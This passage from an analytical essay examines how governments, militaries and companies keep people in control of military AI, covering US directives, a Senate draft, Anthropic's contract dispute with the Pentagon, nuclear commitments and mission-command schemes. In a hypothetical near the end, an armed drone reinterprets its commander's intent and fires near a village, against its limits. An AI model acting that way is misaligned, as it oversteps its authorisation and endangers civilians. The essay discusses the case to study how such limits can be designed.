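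The deadline fell on 3 September, but no revised directive seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The Pentagon may have issued a new one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Meanwhile, it is building the command that would use such weapons, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports is due to reach initial operating capability by October 2027.

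Congress may write some of the rules itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a June draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law. The draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and to let operators supervise and stop them. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses. Such records could show how often officers reject a machine's recommendation, which is unknown for Maven.

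The draft would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking that the systems work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. In early December, Congress was still debating what to put in the bill, according to The Washington Sun.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

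Companies have also tried to reserve decisions for people. Anthropic supplied its model Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used it in operations against Iran. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued.

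Anthropic argued that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that people should make the final decision to use force. Permitting "any lawful use" would not guarantee that the technology is reliable enough or that a person makes the final decision, since American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

The Pentagon argues that commanders should decide because, unlike a company, they answer to an elected government. The June memorandum adds that no company should be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. A company's ability to do so is a source of fragility. If a headquarters plans everything with one model and loses it halfway through a campaign, the harm is much the same whatever the reason for the loss.

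That concern applies much more to a remote off switch than to a restriction written into a contract. If the contract bars Claude from selecting targets, the military knows this before the war and can buy another model for the job. A switch could disable the model without warning in the middle of a battle. Both sides accept reliability as a condition, since Directive 3000.09 itself requires confidence that a weapon will work as intended against an enemy taking countermeasures. They disagree about who judges whether a system has met that condition.

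The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, reports that a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and that an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request for an emergency stay on 8 April. Neither was a final judgment, and the dispute was still open in June.

The dispute hardly concerned command as Simpson and colleagues use the term. An April report by the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists operational planning among Claude's uses, and neither of Anthropic's two conditions would have stopped the model from drafting a campaign plan.

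### What allies and other states promise

British policy and NATO's principles cover more kinds of AI than Directive 3000.09 but are less specific. The British policy, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and applies to AI throughout defence. The Cove summarises its standard as "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility. Both texts are broad enough that they should apply to software that writes campaign plans. But a commander could claim to have overseen a plan after reading a one-page summary or after a week of arguing over it with the staff, and such general principles can't distinguish between the two.

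In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* identifies four common elements in the literature: trained operators, a practical way to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and accountability from design to retirement. Intervention counts as meaningful only if the operator has enough time to understand the information. If a target's file takes five minutes to read, 18 seconds would not be enough. The talks concern weapons, so this standard would also not cover a campaign plan, and a joint statement creates no legal duty.

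Differences between allies become a practical problem when one uses another's software. In a scenario published by The Cove, an Australian commander receives a recommended target from an ally's model at 2:47 in the morning and has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. The commander has to ask a legal adviser whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 gives principles for this situation but no procedure.

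The article suggests several procedures for units to try in exercises. In one, the legal adviser asks five questions, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The adviser in the example has 30 seconds, or six seconds per question, so the staff would have to find most of the answers before the recommendation arrived. Another procedure requires a second officer's consent when the expected harm to civilians passes a set level. This seems more practical, because it delays only strikes where a mistake would be worst.

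The article also suggests repeating the legal review of decision-support software when a supplier updates or replaces the model, because an army may otherwise go to war with a different model from the one it approved.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises to keep people in control concern the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Britain has promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. These are political commitments, and China and the United States have no agreed way to inspect each other's command software.

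A promise that people will make the final decision doesn't cover the warnings and advice that lead to it. During the American false alarm of 1980, people controlled the decision to launch throughout, but the warning was wrong. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use.

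Guidance accompanying Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security repeated this promise as a prohibition. Trump's June memorandum rescinds both the 2024 memorandum and its guidance, presumably including the prohibition. The new memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may contain a replacement, and Congress has separately endorsed the principle that people should carry out a president's nuclear orders. The rescission therefore does not mean that the United States now permits AI to launch nuclear weapons, but it does leave fewer public commitments about warning and advice.

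The Senate draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president could therefore keep full control of the launch decision but choose from a list of targets generated by software.

### Five decisions compared

| Decision | What the texts require | What they leave open |
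|---|---|---|
| Missile interception | Directive 3000.09 lets software fire in defence of a base or crewed ship if an operator supervises and can intervene. | How much time or evidence the operator needs |
| Target nomination | The 2026 US doctrine warns against relying too much on AI. British and NATO principles call for human oversight or responsibility. | Directive 3000.09 does not cover targeting software that is separate from a weapon. |
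| Strike approval | Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, and the 42 states want meaningful human control. | Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. |
| Campaign plan | British and NATO principles apply in general terms. The June memorandum requires controllable AI and a human chain of command. | Directive 3000.09 and the 42-state statement concern weapons. None of the public texts reserves particular planning choices for people. |
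| Nuclear use | The US–China statement keeps the decision under human control. | The statement does not cover warning, targeting or advice. |

Campaign plans have the least specific protection, although they are the kind of decision that most worried Simpson and colleagues. Goldfarb and Lindsay also put strategy and command among the tasks where people have the advantage. The gap probably exists partly because governments wrote most of these rules in response to fears about weapons that kill without permission. A bad campaign plan looks safer than such a weapon because it passes through many people before anyone dies, but each of them may check only their own part.

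### Limits set before deployment

If nobody has time to approve each action, people can still exercise judgement by setting limits beforehand. How well this works depends largely on what a commander can do when conditions change.

Suppose a commander authorises a group of drones to attack an armoured column inside a 20-kilometre square for the next six hours, and refugees later enter the square. The commander can shrink the square or recall the drones if the radio link works, but if the enemy is jamming the link, the drones keep their original permission until it runs out. If the refugees arrive at a random moment in the six hours, the permission has three hours left on average.

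A permission that lasts one hour reduces that average to 30 minutes. But the commander must then renew it every hour, and if jamming blocks the renewal, the drones can't defend anyone after the first hour. A short limit suits an attack near civilians, where the force can safely stop, while a longer one may suit the defence of a ship under fire, which could sink before the commander renews the permission.

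Preset conditions can partly replace time limits. *Meaningful Human Command* describes researcher Kate Devitt's idea that a commander would write instructions in advance for a range of situations, such as stopping all attacks if the drones detect more than a few civilian vehicles. She took the idea from the advance directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak. Such instructions work for changes that someone has foreseen and that sensors can detect, but drones can't detect, for example, that an ally has just threatened to leave the war.

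### Moving up and down a scale of autonomy

In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose changing AI's autonomy as the risk changes. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, AI finds patterns and a person decides. At the second, it ranks and shapes the options. At the third, it carries out limited tasks under supervision, and at the fourth, it selects and executes actions within a defined mission. At the fifth, it acts by itself across complex environments, and people influence it only through design, doctrine and limits.

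Agent Network, as officials describe it, works at about the second level, where the software has already narrowed the commander's options. Annett and Giordano want officers at that level to question the software's assumptions. At the higher levels, they want fixed points where a person must approve any escalation, and records that others can audit.

This lets a commander adjust the software's role as conditions change. If neutral ships enter a strait, for example, software that had been reassigning aircraft by itself can go back to making recommendations. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the ships, the link has to work, and officers have to be ready to take over. A headquarters that has cut its planning staff might have too few officers to move back down the scale.

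The proposal is less clear about emergencies. Annett and Giordano want more human involvement when the risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short. A mobile launcher about to fire at a city meets both conditions, a problem that A3IC2's allocation rule also had. Annett and Giordano's essay sets no thresholds and reports no trial.

Their definition of meaningful involvement is also broad, because it includes the power to override a system either at the time of a decision or through "upstream design authority". An engineer who set the system's limits two years before a strike could count as meaningfully involved, even if no one on duty understood the strike.

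### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command*, co-written by Hussein Abbass, one of A3IC2's designers, treats the machine more like a subordinate under mission command. The commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine decides how to do the job. Hepworth, Abbass and their co-authors argue that constant human control would waste the machine's speed and fail whenever the enemy cut the communications link.

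They illustrate the idea with an imaginary robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees. The orders put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey (three minutes on a one-hour trip), the vehicle must report back with a recommendation.

The vehicle first slows down because it is raising dust. Slowing down adds 2 to 3 percent, and the vehicle is allowed to do it without asking. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour, inferring that the commander's top priorities are to save the soldier and keep the vehicle hidden. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

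A good human driver would probably do the same. The story also shows the harm that rigid limits can do, since the passenger might die if the vehicle stopped at the tree to wait for a signal. Of the three approaches, this one works best when there is an unforeseen change.

The same freedom would be much more dangerous in a weapon. An armed drone might have orders to destroy a rocket launcher but not to fire within 500 metres of houses. If the launcher stopped 400 metres from a village and the link failed, a drone that reasoned like the vehicle might decide that the commander cared most about destroying the launcher, and fire. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits must break off or get further instructions. The directive does not apply to the unarmed vehicle, so the two can follow different rules.

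The vehicle's success also depends on whether it understood the commander's intent. It repeated its orders before leaving, as a human subordinate would in a back briefing, but nobody had discussed taking a 7 percent detour without a radio. In the story, the commander happens to agree with the decision. A real trial would have to include cases in which the machine guesses wrong, and count how often commanders would have refused permission.

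A commander could allow software that loses its link to depart from orders by holding fire, turning back or taking a longer route, but not by attacking a new target or entering a new area. This would prevent the drone from firing near the village. But a drone that turns back may leave troops without protection, so the commander would still need to name in advance the few defensive tasks that must continue.
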